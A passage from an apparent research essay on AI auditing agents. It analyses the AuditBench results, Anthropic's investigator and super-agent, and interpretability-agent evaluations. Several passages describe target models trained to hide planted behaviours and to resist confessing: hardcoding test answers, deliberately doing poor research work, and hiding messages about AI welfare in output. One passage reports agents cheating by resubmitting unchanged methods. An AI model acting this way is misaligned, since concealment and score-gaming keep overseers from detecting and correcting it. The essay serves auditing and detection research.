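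AuditBench also has no scaffolded version of ordinary chat, so we can't tell how much the unusual sampling methods contribute once a helper writes the inputs. Testing a few more versions would distinguish between these explanations.

| Version | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Plain tool, with the helper's advice in the agent's prompt | Whether the advice is enough |
| Tool that runs one input from the agent 100 times | Whether more replies help without more variety |
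| Scaffolded tool, limited to as many replies as the plain agent reads | Whether the helper's inputs are better, reply for reply |
| Scaffolded tool that ignores the agent's hint | Whether the agent's guidance matters |
| Helper that writes 100 ordinary chat messages | Whether the sampling method matters |

The effects are large enough that four runs per target might be enough. With 224 runs per version, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of 4.7 points for reruns on the same targets. The version with a limit on replies would be especially useful to anyone who pays for each query, because the published results don't show whether a helper is worth having when replies are limited.

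### Scoring a tool without an agent

Full agent runs are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool by itself on fixed inputs and scored the output in two ways.

For the single-turn score, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads all the output in one prompt and predicts ten possible behaviours. A classifier grades these predictions by the same rule as the agent's. For the strong-evidence score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the planted behaviour and one piece of output at a time. It judges whether that piece would point an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour towards it. The tool's score is the share of targets for which at least 10% of the pieces pass.

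Some tools did well on these tests but didn't make the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the gap could exist because the tests and the agent use the tools differently.

One difference is that the tests collect more output than agents often do. For the sampling tools, the tests use 50 outputs per target. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March that agents often used even an informative tool only five to ten times before going back to chat. If 10% of a tool's outputs contain strong evidence, which is just enough to pass, the chance of seeing at least one such output is 99.5% with 50 outputs, 65% with ten and 41% with five.

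The inputs differ as well. The prefilling test uses openings that the researchers wrote to draw out confessions, whereas the agent has to write its own. The text completion test samples 50 continuations of the word "Dear". The test for tools that read activations uses one prompt, "What is your goal?", but the agent receives a report on 50 prompts and has much more to sort through.

Hindsight also raises the strong-evidence score. A feature about programming problems looks like an excellent clue to a judge that has been told the target cheats on coding tests, but the agent sees that feature in a long list with nothing to mark it as important. Sheshadri and colleagues told the judge to reject clues that a busy investigator would miss, but it's hard to tell what someone would miss when you already know the answer. The single-turn score avoids this problem because the model that makes the predictions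 isn't told the behaviour either.

A tool's good score may also depend as much on the target model as on the tool. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is the military. They trained each quirk into the models with seven methods and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. Activation oracles, steering and the logit lens still did much better on some versions than on others. No training method consistently made the quirks easiest to detect, so one can't simply correct a tool's score for the method used. Even without an agent involved, a tool that passes a test on one set of models could fail on another set trained to have the same quirks.

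### Tools left unused

These differences are only part of the explanation, because agents also often ignored tools that could have helped them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the scaffolded version reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

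Failure to call the tool can't be the only problem, though. If the third of runs that did use plain text completion had gained 22.5 points, as the scaffolded version did, the average over all runs would have risen by 7.5 points to 43%, but it was 35.0% at most. So even the agents that called the tool seem to have gained little from it, probably because they made few calls or chose poor inputs. This assumes those runs were otherwise typical. If agents mainly try an unfamiliar tool when an investigation is going badly, the tool could have helped more than the average suggests.

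The agent's instructions may have discouraged it from using the tools. Its system prompt includes the line "Do not spend turns using a tool just because it exists." The prompt also recommends controlled comparisons, in which the agent changes one detail of a question and compares the answers. This is sensible advice for testing a hypothesis, but it's easier to follow in chat than with raw text, and it doesn't help an agent that has no hypothesis yet. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of removing the line about tools or adding an instruction to call each tool at least 20 times. Either change would take much less work than building a helper model.

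### How Petri's summaries changed the search

Agents did use Petri's summaries, but the summaries seem to have drawn them away from investigations that would have succeeded. The overall drop from 35.5% to 30.9% is only about two standard errors for reruns on the same targets, so alone it is weak evidence. The changes on individual behaviours are much clearer. Petri made the agent much better at finding the habit of deferring to users and much worse at finding the concern for animal welfare.

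Sheshadri and colleagues found that in runs where the agent read the summaries, it probed the target about a third as often as in runs with chat alone. In half of the runs where it read them, the agent used its probes to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Sabotage scenarios naturally produce conversations that look like self-preservation, and the judge selected the most alarming ones. A target that withholds information to protect animals may look unremarkable by comparison.

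Text from tools doesn't count towards the agent's budget, so the agent still had 25,000 tokens to generate after receiving the summaries. It must have used more of them on things other than probing, such as analysing the summaries or writing up candidate behaviours. It may have explored less because it already had 50 summaries full of suspicious behaviour.

A simple remedy would be to withhold the summaries until the agent has used half its budget. By then it would often have found the concern for animal welfare on its own, and it could still use Petri to look for behaviours that only emerge over several turns. Better scenarios might help more. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's default list, which its developers hadn't written to cover every kind of worrying behaviour. The result is therefore weak evidence about what Petri could do with scenarios suited to the task.

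### When the evidence doesn't lead to a hypothesis

Agents sometimes received relevant evidence and still missed the behaviour. One AuditBench model cheats on programming problems that have no real solution by hardcoding the expected test answers and presenting the code as a complete solution. The SAE tool returned a feature about input and output formats in competitive programming, which points to the right subject. Sheshadri and colleagues report that agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and didn't discover the cheating.

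The same tool had helped with the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, probably because that behaviour is easier to trigger. An agent that thinks of AI policy can bring out the bias by asking about a particular bill. An agent that thinks of programming still has to come up with an impossible problem, supply tests and check whether the code really solves it. The feature's label doesn't mention tests or cheating, so the agent has to think of testing for cheating itself.

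The problem extends beyond internal features. Petri's summaries directly described how one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents interpreted this as sycophancy and gave the wrong answer. They may have been too quick to settle on a familiar problem. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a similar weakness in Anthropic's earlier investigator, which tended to fixate on early hypotheses.

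Scaffolded text completion may sometimes spare the agent from having to infer the target's behaviour. The document-trained targets learned their behaviours from thousands of fictional reports about an AI model that has them. If a helper writes the opening of such a report, the target may continue it with a plain description of its own behaviour, and the agent only has to recognise that the description is true. This would explain why the tool works best on those targets, and would also mean that its success depends partly on the target having been trained on descriptions of the behaviour.

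### Stronger agents and other later work

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the scaffold may matter less as agents become more capable. There doesn't appear to be a published rerun of AuditBench with a stronger agent or one trained to use these tools. A rerun would need to test both the plain and the scaffolded tools. If a stronger agent scored 60% with plain text completion and 62% with scaffolded text completion, it would have learned to do the helper's job. If it scored 50% and 73%, it would be better at investigating in general but would still need the helper as much as Haiku does.

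A later project, *WaXup* (2026), uses AuditBench's models without relying on an agent to choose tools. It trains an "introspector" to state a target's hidden behaviour, and tests it on the 56 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model. With this training, the introspector stated a larger share of the behaviours than with a baseline method, for all four types of target. An introspector that states the behaviour spares an agent much of the work of interpreting clues. But the test measures only the introspector's statements, so it has the same limitation as the other scores for tools on their own, and an agent would still have to decide whether to believe them.

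The best evidence on stronger agents comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who asked agents to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the target's behaviour. The agents could call a tool that reads activations up to five times and, unlike AuditBench's agent, could choose which parts of the conversation to examine. None of the three tools tested improved Claude Opus 4.8's predictions, and results were similar for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

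Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule out poor use of the tools by varying the number of calls and positions examined, rewriting the prompts by hand, and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. None of these changes helped. The tools' output did change the agents' answers, but the cases where it helped were offset by cases where it misled them or left out what they needed.

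The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but hardly ever connected them. One of the tools, a natural-language autoencoder, describes activations in ordinary sentences. For edits that changed the behaviour, its descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. When the link is missing from the output, even a more capable agent can only guess it from the conversation, which doesn't require the tool.

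This task gives the agent a hypothesis to judge, whereas an AuditBench agent has to find one, and many researchers think these tools are most useful for finding hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of some odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. In all four cases, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have saved some work, since a guessed cause has to be picked out from the alternatives. But these examples suggest that a strong agent will need less help to explain a behaviour once someone has noticed it, and in AuditBench, noticing the behaviour is often the hard part.

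## Longer runs and many combined runs

A researcher with a fixed budget can run one long investigation, or run several shorter ones and combine their findings. In a long run, the agent can build each experiment on the results of the last. Separate runs lose that advantage, but a bad start spoils only one of them. The better choice depends on why investigations fail.

### How many probes are enough

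For some of FIND's numeric functions, we can calculate how many probes an agent needs. Schwettmann and colleagues made some functions return junk values on an interval and behave normally everywhere else. A finite interval is 5 to 20 units long, and the agent can test any value from −128 to 128, a range of 256. If it picks *n* values at random, the chance that at least one lands in an interval of length *L* is

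1 − (1 − *L*/256)ⁿ.

| Interval length | Chance of a hit with 20 random probes | Random probes for a 95% chance | Evenly spaced probes that cannot miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 152 | 52 |
| 10 | 55% | 75 | 26 |
| 20 | 80% | 37 | 13 |

Hitting an interval takes far fewer evenly spaced probes than random ones, because random probes bunch together and leave gaps. Splitting random probes between runs doesn't change the chance of a hit. Two runs with 20 random probes each have the same 80% chance of hitting an interval of length 10 as one run with 40. But if both runs use the same evenly spaced grid, the second run adds nothing.

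The agent also has to report where the interval begins and ends, and a longer run has an advantage here. After 26 evenly spaced probes, each end could be anywhere in a gap of about 10 units. Testing the middle of the gap halves it, so seven more probes per end narrow each gap to less than 0.1 units. That makes 40 probes in total, while a grid with the same precision would take about 2,560. But the agent has to see the result of each extra probe before choosing the next, so short runs that don't share results can't divide the work between them.

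The agents tested in 2023 rarely got that far, averaging only 1.4 to 4.1 exchanges with the function, depending on the model. But they could have tested more values in each exchange. When GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, it sent all 101 values in one call. Another 156 values would have covered the whole range and put at least one value in every interval in the table. Agents that missed small corruptions would probably have benefited more from a plan for covering the range than from a larger budget.

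An agent gains little on FIND's scores from this extra work. Suppose the function is |*x*| except between 100 and 110, where it returns its average value of 64. An agent that reports |*x*| and misses the exception still passes easily, because its normalised error is about 0.01 and the threshold is 0.1. Pass rates could therefore stay flat as the number of probes increases, even if the agents' descriptions improve.

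### Accuracy against run length

Sheshadri and colleagues stopped every AuditBench run after 25,000 generated tokens, so their results can't directly show how accuracy depends on run length. SAIA has the clearest curves so far, but they show its predictiveness score over the rounds, not how often it named the planted cause.

Researchers could estimate how accuracy changes with run length on AuditBench without running the agent again. If the transcripts record each change to the agent's running list of candidate behaviours, the classifier that grades the final predictions could also grade the list after every 5,000 tokens. Accuracy that is still rising at 25,000 tokens would suggest that agents need longer runs, while a flat curve would suggest that they get stuck. The agent might behave differently if it knew it had more time, so researchers would still need to confirm the result with a few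 longer runs.

Two separate runs are a useful standard for judging a longer one. If a single run succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of two runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². At AuditBench's average success rate of 35.5%, that probability is 58%, assuming for now that all targets are equally hard. A run of 50,000 tokens would therefore have to succeed 58% of the time to match two ordinary runs, if someone always recognised a correct finding when either run produced one. In practice people sometimes miss it, so the longer run could be the better choice at a somewhat lower success rate.

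### Fixation on early hypotheses

A longer run helps less if the agent keeps pursuing a wrong idea, which Anthropic found its 2025 investigator tended to do. The agent also had trouble tracking its progress over a long investigation, in ways that a human wouldn't. According to a reading group's notes on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, agents also often failed to page through long tool results. An agent that reads only the first page can easily miss evidence that its idea is wrong.

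A simple model shows how much fixation matters. Divide a long run into *n* segments, each as long as an ordinary run. An agent with a fresh idea finds the answer in a segment with probability *p*, and an agent stuck on an old wrong idea never does. After each failed segment, the agent stays stuck with probability *f*. The chance that it finds the answer by the end is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − (1 − *f*)*p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

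With *p* = 0.13 and ten segments, a long run has a 75% chance of finding the right answer if the agent always starts afresh after a failure. This falls to 52% if the agent stays stuck half the time and to 23% if it stays stuck nine times out of ten. Ten separate runs would still have a 75% chance of including the right answer, because each starts without the others' mistakes. The model leaves out what an agent learns from its failures during a long run, so it underestimates the chance of success for agents that use them well.

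Newer agents do sometimes abandon their own explanations. *Compiled Agency* (2026) studied coding agents that write programs to play games, including StarCraft II and Civilization. Its audit counted an episode of research only if the agent had run a test that could distinguish between explanations. The researchers reread two Civilization sessions in full, with 31 and 127 such episodes, and found that the agent revised or rejected its own explanation 26% of the time. In one case, the agent decided that enemy attacks were killing its settlers and built escorts. After this failed twice, it concluded that combat wasn't the cause, required a food surplus before building settlers, and confirmed in a replay that a new settler survived.

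This is encouraging, but the 26% doesn't measure how many wrong explanations the agents kept. The game also gave unusually clear feedback, because the settlers still died even with escorts. An interpretability agent testing for the wrong behaviour may get results that seem to support its explanation. For example, an agent testing for flattery can probably find a few compliments in almost any language model's replies.

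### How Anthropic raised 13% to 42%

Anthropic dealt with fixation by running many investigators in parallel and giving their findings to an outer "super-agent". This raised the success rate from 13% to 42% in the auditing game with the model that exploits reward-model quirks. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* puts the single-investigator rate at 10 to 13%.

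According to the reading group's notes, the super-agent started with ten randomly chosen reports from earlier investigations. TAO Daily's *Anthropic deploys AI agents to audit models for safety* also reports ten. Anthropic described the super-agent as an agentic loop, so it could probably run further experiments after reading the reports, not just choose among their answers.

If each of *n* independent runs succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

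1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At *p* = 0.13, ten runs have a 75% chance of including a correct report. The super-agent's 42% is about what four runs would give if someone could always pick out the correct report. At *p* = 0.10, ten runs have a 65% chance, and 42% corresponds to about five runs. So if the super-agent only chose among the reports, it picked a correct one just 56 to 64% of the time when one was available.

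But the super-agent may also have combined clues that no single investigator had put together. The target had more than fifty separate biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. Someone who reads ten reports, each describing a few of these biases, might suspect a common cause more readily than someone who reads about only one bias. An investigator also had to trace the biases to the training data, and a published summary of *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* attributes many failures to fixation or to ignoring that data. One report that mentioned the relevant documents could have pointed the super-agent to them.

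Anthropic could test this by giving the super-agent ten reports from investigations that had all failed. If it still solved the game much more than 13% of the time, it would have to be combining clues or benefiting from its own further work. Running it for the same amount of time with no reports would separate those two explanations.

The published comparison also doesn't hold the budget fixed. A single investigation took three to eight hours, depending on tool use, so ten took about 30 to 80 agent-hours, plus the super-agent's own time. We don't know how one investigator would have done with the same total budget, though its trouble with fixation and memory suggests that running it ten times as long would have brought far less than ten times the benefit. Because the game has only one target, we also can't assume that pooling would triple the success rate elsewhere.

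### Choosing the right finding

Choosing among ten reports is hard because the correct one may look no more convincing than the rest. An agent fixated on a wrong hypothesis writes as confidently as a successful one, and it may have collected plenty of evidence for that hypothesis.

Taking the most common answer helps only if agents give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose 13% of runs give the right answer, 30% give the same wrong answer (such as "the model flatters users") and the rest each give a different wrong answer. With ten runs, and ties broken at random, the most common answer is right about 18% of the time. With a hundred runs, it is right less than 1% of the time, because the common wrong answer almost always outnumbers the right one in a sample that large.

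If no wrong answer appeared in more than 2% of runs, the right answer would nearly always win a vote among a hundred runs, even though each run was right only 13% of the time. Whether voting works therefore depends on how varied the mistakes are, which a single-run success rate doesn't measure.

AuditBench's agents repeat some mistakes, such as looking for self-preservation after reading Petri's summaries. When every run receives the same misleading evidence, agreement between runs is weak evidence that they are right.

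A better method is to test each finding on the target again. Suppose the test accepts a correct finding with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*, and we choose at random among the findings it accepts. For each run, the chance of a correct finding that passes is *a* = *pt*, and the chance of a wrong one that passes is *b* = (1 − *p*)*f*. With *n* runs, we end up with the right answer with probability

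(1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)ⁿ) × *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The table uses *p* = 0.13 and *t* = 0.9.

| Wrong findings that pass | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66% | 87% |
| 10% | 51% | 57% |
| 30% | 31% | 31% |

If the test accepts 30% of wrong findings, runs beyond the tenth add almost nothing, because each one adds false findings as well as true ones. Lowering that rate to 10% would add 20 points without any extra runs. The model assumes that the test judges each finding independently. The results would be worse if many runs reported the same wrong answer and the test tended to accept it.

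An agent doesn't need to be stronger than the investigators to choose between their answers. In *DeepFact* (2026), agents checked factual claims independently, then each chose between its own verdict and another agent's. In every pairing, the combined verdicts were more accurate than the other agent's alone. Strong agents reviewing weak ones did about as well as weak agents reviewing strong ones, which suggests the available evidence limited accuracy more than the reviewer's skill did.

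This supports using even a modest model as the selector, with two reservations. A factual claim is easier to judge than an open question about what a model might be hiding, because it is clear what to look for. A selector that only reads existing reports also can't supply evidence missing from all of them. If none of ten investigators asked about AI policy, the selector won't find a bias about AI regulation in their reports.

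Selecting by a noisy score creates another problem, because the winner may have scored highest by luck. Suppose ten explanations are equally good, and each predicts 75% of images correctly on average. If we test each on 20 images and keep the best score, that score will average about 89%, but the winner should score only about 75% on new images. The same bias affects any best-of-ten baseline, such as the one in SAIA's evaluation, unless the researchers score the winner again.

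Agents can also exploit this kind of luck. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs by agents that develop alignment methods. One form was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. An interpretability agent that can test its conclusion without limit could do the same, perhaps unintentionally. Its scaffold should count every attempt and use new inputs for the final test.

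### Agents that share findings during a run

Agents can also share findings while they work. Anthropic tried this in a search for software vulnerabilities, with 45 agents that had identical instructions, separate virtual machines and a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and an arbiter agent decided whether each submission was valid and new. Interpretability agents could use a similar forum to avoid repeating experiments. Judging their submissions would be harder, because a working exploit proves that a vulnerability exists, while one suspicious reply from a model can have many explanations.

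Sharing too early could also spread a wrong idea to every agent, which would remove the main advantage of separate runs. In Thomson Reuters' *Flag game building better agent teams*, Pavlova and Tanaka increased the number of communicating agents from 4 to 128 in a game with a known answer. Accuracy rose at first and then, to their surprise, fell. The game is very different from interpretability work, so we can't infer much about investigators from the number at which accuracy began to fall. But the result shows that adding agents who communicate can make a group less accurate, whereas adding independent runs can't lower the chance that at least one succeeds.

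A compromise would be to let each agent work alone until it has written down its hypotheses, then show it the others' results. Or the agents could share only their data, such as the inputs they tried and the target's replies. That would prevent duplicate experiments without exposing agents to each other's hypotheses.

### Why averages mislead across targets

Anthropic's game has one target, so a single success probability describes it well. With many targets, using the average success rate in the formula can give a badly wrong answer. If every AuditBench target were equally hard, an average of 35.5% would mean that ten runs include at least one success 99% of the time. If half the targets were impossible for the agent and it solved the rest 71% of the time, the average would still be 35.5%, but ten runs would include a success on only 50% of targets, and another hundred runs wouldn't raise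 that figure.

The real distribution is somewhere between these cases. The agent nearly always finds the concern for animal welfare, so repeating those runs has almost no value. It found the habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64 runs. If the four versions of that model are equally hard, ten runs would include at least one success about 95% of the time. Extra runs help most with targets like these, which the agent solves only sometimes.

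For the hardest targets, 16 runs are too few to tell whether repetition would work. One of the models opposed to AI regulation, for example, had 1 success in 16 runs. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 30%, so the chance of at least one success in ten runs could be from 2% to 97%.

We can get a better overall estimate by averaging over all 56 targets. If *c* of a target's 16 runs succeeded, the chance that *k* runs drawn at random from the 16 include at least one success is

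1 − C(16 − *c*, *k*)/C(16, *k*),

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. For the AI regulation model, with *c* = 1 and *k* = 10, this gives 10/16, or 62.5%. That figure is very uncertain for one target, but the errors largely average out over many. Sheshadri and colleagues report results for each target separately, so anyone could draw the whole curve from one run to 16 without running the agent again.

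The curve would show what perfect selection could achieve. It would need careful reading because each run may submit ten predictions, so ten runs could submit a hundred. A fair test would give a selector ten reports and let it submit only ten predictions of its own. This test would take just one new selector run per target, since the reports already exist.

Some evidence already suggests that repeated runs fail on certain targets. Anthropic also tested a chat-only version of its investigator on ten models whose system prompts told them to behave in an undesirable way. According to the reading group's notes, the agent had 50 runs for each behaviour and failed to identify two behaviours, hardcoding the answers to programming tests and deliberately doing poor work on research tasks. If "failed" means no successes in 50 runs, the success rate for each is probably below 6%.

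A separate red-teaming agent made two attempts with each of 255 written instructions. It found seven of the ten behaviours, and VentureBeat reports that it had trouble with the same subtle or hard-to-trigger ones as Anthropic's other agents. According to the reading group's notes, the coding problems it wrote weren't very hard. This could explain why it missed the hardcoding, since a model that can solve a problem properly doesn't need to fake the solution. If an agent always writes easy problems, more attempts probably won't help it find this behaviour.

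Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary chat also often fails to trigger the behavior of one AuditBench model, which hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when the context suggests that it is generating synthetic data. More runs help only if some of them create that context.

### Varying the runs

Giving the runs different tools can make their failures less alike. On AuditBench, chat alone worked better for finding the concern for animal welfare, while Petri's summaries worked better for finding the habit of deferring to users. These results let us estimate how often at least one of two runs would succeed, again assuming that the four versions of each behaviour are equally hard.

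| Two runs | Animal welfare | Deferring to users |
|---|---|---|
| Both with chat alone | 99.6% | 46% |
| Both with Petri's summaries | 82% | 87% |
| One of each | 97% | 74% |

On average, the mixed pair beats two runs with chat alone by 13 points, although two runs with Petri do about as well as the mixed pair. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours to show how the tools differ, and Petri did slightly worse than chat alone over all targets. The mixed pair is mainly useful when a researcher doesn't know in advance which tool suits the target.

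Researchers could also vary the instructions, which takes even fewer resources. They could assign each run a different area to explore, such as politics, coding or the user's identity, or tell later runs which hypotheses earlier ones had already tested. The runs would be less independent but would cover more ground. For the model that hardcodes test answers, a single run told to try unsolvable programming problems might be more useful than another fifty runs with the original prompt.

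## Which gains hold on harder targets

A tool can show a large average gain on a testbed and still help only with the easiest targets. AuditBench can be used to check this because it includes four versions of every hidden behaviour, some much harder to investigate than others.

### Four versions of each behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the targets on documents and half on transcripts. For the document-trained targets, a language model first generated a fictional world in which researchers discover the behaviour in PRISM-4, the fictitious assistant that every target plays. A second model wrote 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of PRISM-4, and the target learned to predict their text, so its training data described the behaviour instead of demonstrating it.

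For the transcript-trained targets, a language model with secret instructions played PRISM-4 and displayed the behaviour in conversation. Each target then learned to imitate that model's replies in 3,000 of these conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones, so its training included examples of the behaviour but no descriptions of it.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when someone asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them not to confess. An automated red-teamer extracted confessions from a model that was playing PRISM-4, and another model rewrote those replies so that they gave nothing away. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the target learned to imitate the rewritten replies. In Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), it also received the original confessions as examples of what not to write. If π(*y*) is the probability that the target gives a reply *y*, and π₀(*y*) was that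 probability before this training, KTO raises

log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

for the rewritten replies and lowers it for the confessions. SFT never lowers the probability of a confession directly, which may be why the KTO-trained models confessed less often.

| Target's training | Average success over tools | White-box tools compared with chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, SFT | 51.3% (highest) | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
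| Documents, KTO | in between | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Transcripts, SFT | in between | 34.4% against 33.5% | about 31% over both transcript types |
| Transcripts, KTO | 22.2% (lowest) | 3.8 points lower | about 31% over both transcript types |

The 31% is calculated from the tool's overall success rate. Each type makes up a quarter of the targets, and scaffolded text completion succeeds in 58.0% of all runs, so its rates on the two transcript-trained types must average about 31%.

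### How much of the scaffolding gain survives

On the easiest targets, scaffolded text completion beat chat alone by 46 points. On the hardest, nine of the 12 tools scored below chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The tools averaged 22.2% on these hardest targets, so chat must have scored at least 21.7%. Chat scored 33.5% on the SFT-trained transcript models, so its average across transcript-trained targets was at least 27.6%. Scaffolded text completion improved on that average by less than four points.

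Text completion suits the document-trained models because it lets them continue the kind of report they were trained on. The training against confession used conversations, so it may have had little effect on what the models write outside conversations. Text completion's success rate fell only from 86.6% to 82.6% with KTO, which could be chance.

A model trained on transcripts has no such documents to reproduce. For example, the model that hardcodes test answers was trained on conversations that contained fake solutions but were meant to conceal the habit, not describe it. Other sampling methods can still work on these models, as scaffolded user sampling did on the one that favours Anthropic's researchers.

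When a real model picks up a behaviour because its developer rewarded certain replies, the process probably resembles transcript training more than document training. If so, the 86.6% is weak evidence of how well text completion would do in a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which version best represents future models. Each of the 56 targets was also trained narrowly on one behaviour, and a behaviour that emerged from broad training could be harder to find than any of these.

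### White-box tools after KTO

Most of the loss that the table shows for white-box tools on KTO-trained models probably comes from one tool, honesty steering. It scored 11 points below chat on the easiest targets and 13 points below overall, so it must have averaged about 14 points below chat on the other three types. The other four white-box tools scored about 11 points above chat on the easiest targets. If honesty steering's loss was similar on each of the other three types, those four tools were only about one point below chat on KTO-trained models, which means they lost their benefit there but probably did little harm.

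Tuning may explain part of this, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 targets that were all SFT-trained. Prefill-derived steering also pushes the target towards confessing, which KTO trains against. Researchers could retune the tools on a few KTO-trained models and measure how much of the lost benefit returns on the rest.

The finding that nine tools scored below chat alone on the hardest targets is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 12 comparisons use the same chat result. Chat alone had 224 runs on that target type, so its success rate of about 25% has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If that rate was three points too high by chance, several tools would fall below it for that reason alone. The lack of any large gain is more convincing, since a true gain of 20 points would almost certainly have appeared in the results.

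Self-reflection in vision models followed a similar pattern, with SAIA's advantage over its rivals shrinking when the planted reliance was weak.

### Components of trained language models

When a trained network has no planted answer, researchers need another standard for grading the agent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* uses explanations that human researchers had already published in six studies of circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a task. In one task, GPT-2 Small receives the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". For each task, the human researchers had identified between 8 and 64 components that matter and sorted them into two to seven groups by function.

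The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and had to explain each one. It could read a head's attention pattern, which shows the earlier words the head draws information from, or apply the logit lens to see which tokens a component promotes. It could also swap a component's output between two prompts, as Zeng and colleagues did with their permutation network. After each round of experiments, it wrote several hypotheses and designed the next round to test them. It averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

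The agent did about as well as a one-shot system that only read a fixed batch of results, and neither consistently agreed with the human researchers. GPT-5 matched each system's explanation of a component to the closest published explanation, and the match counted as correct if the component belonged to the group which that published explanation described.

One possible reason is that the fixed batch already contained most of what the agent needed. GPT-4 similarly gained nothing from experiments on FIND's concept functions once it had good exemplars. The scoring may also be too coarse to show a difference. On the task with only two groups, a judge picking at random would be right about half the time.

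The researchers give several reasons to distrust the comparison, including that the published explanations may be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study had labelled an attention head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head accurately could therefore lose points for disagreeing with the label.

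The scores also don't measure how a system reached its answer. The agent often wrote new prompts to see whether a pattern held beyond the examples. To test whether a head was specific to giving, it tried a sentence in which one person talks to another in a park. In another test, it replaced the people with a company and its client. Such experiments could show that a head does something broader than the published task required, but an explanation that includes this gets no extra credit.

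A third problem is that the model may already know the answers. Claude could list the heads in the GPT-2 circuit for the "Mary" task, with their positions and functions, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. On a task about tracking which object is in which box, Claude guessed an explanation similar to the published one. Claude didn't mention recognising the "Mary" task during its investigations and mostly avoided the original study's terms, so its explanations alone would not have revealed the problem.

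To see whether the systems used their evidence at all, the researchers corrupted it. They shuffled the experimental results and mixed them with the real ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

Accuracy hardly changed at moderate levels of noise but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. Memory alone can't explain the scores, because a system that only recited the published study would have done equally well with pure noise. Scores may have stayed stable at moderate noise because Claude filled the gaps from memory, or because the real pattern was still visible.

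### Grading without human explanations

The same researchers tried a score that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads in a circuit, they swapped the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to and measured the change in the model's predictions. They did the same for the weights that determine what a head outputs, then averaged the two changes to get a distance between the heads.

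A good grouping should put heads with small distances together. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

(*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*),

which is close to 1 if the head clearly belongs in its group and negative if another group would suit it better. The table gives average scores for random groups, the groups in the published studies, and those that the two systems produced.

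| Task | Random | Published | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" task, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| "Mary" task, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on all five tasks, but the agent beat the one-shot system on only two. On most tasks, the gap between the two systems' scores was also about as large as the variation between runs. So even a score that doesn't depend on human labels doesn't clearly show that the agent's experiments help.

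A different problem with this score is that it only measures whether the agent grouped similar heads, so an agent could group them all correctly and still be wrong about what they do. The score would still be useful for choosing between runs, because higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree better with the published ones on four of the five tasks.

### What SAGE's scores measure

Researchers who study SAE features usually have no careful human analysis to compare with, so they mostly grade an explanation by how well it predicts when the feature activates. FeatureExplainer ranks its hypotheses the same way. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test an agent on 120 features from three language models.

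SAGE starts with texts that strongly activate a feature and writes several possible explanations of the feature. GPT-5 writes a sentence to test each explanation, runs it through the target model, and reads the activation. It then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or keeps it and tries another sentence. One feature was publicly labeled as responding to English contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

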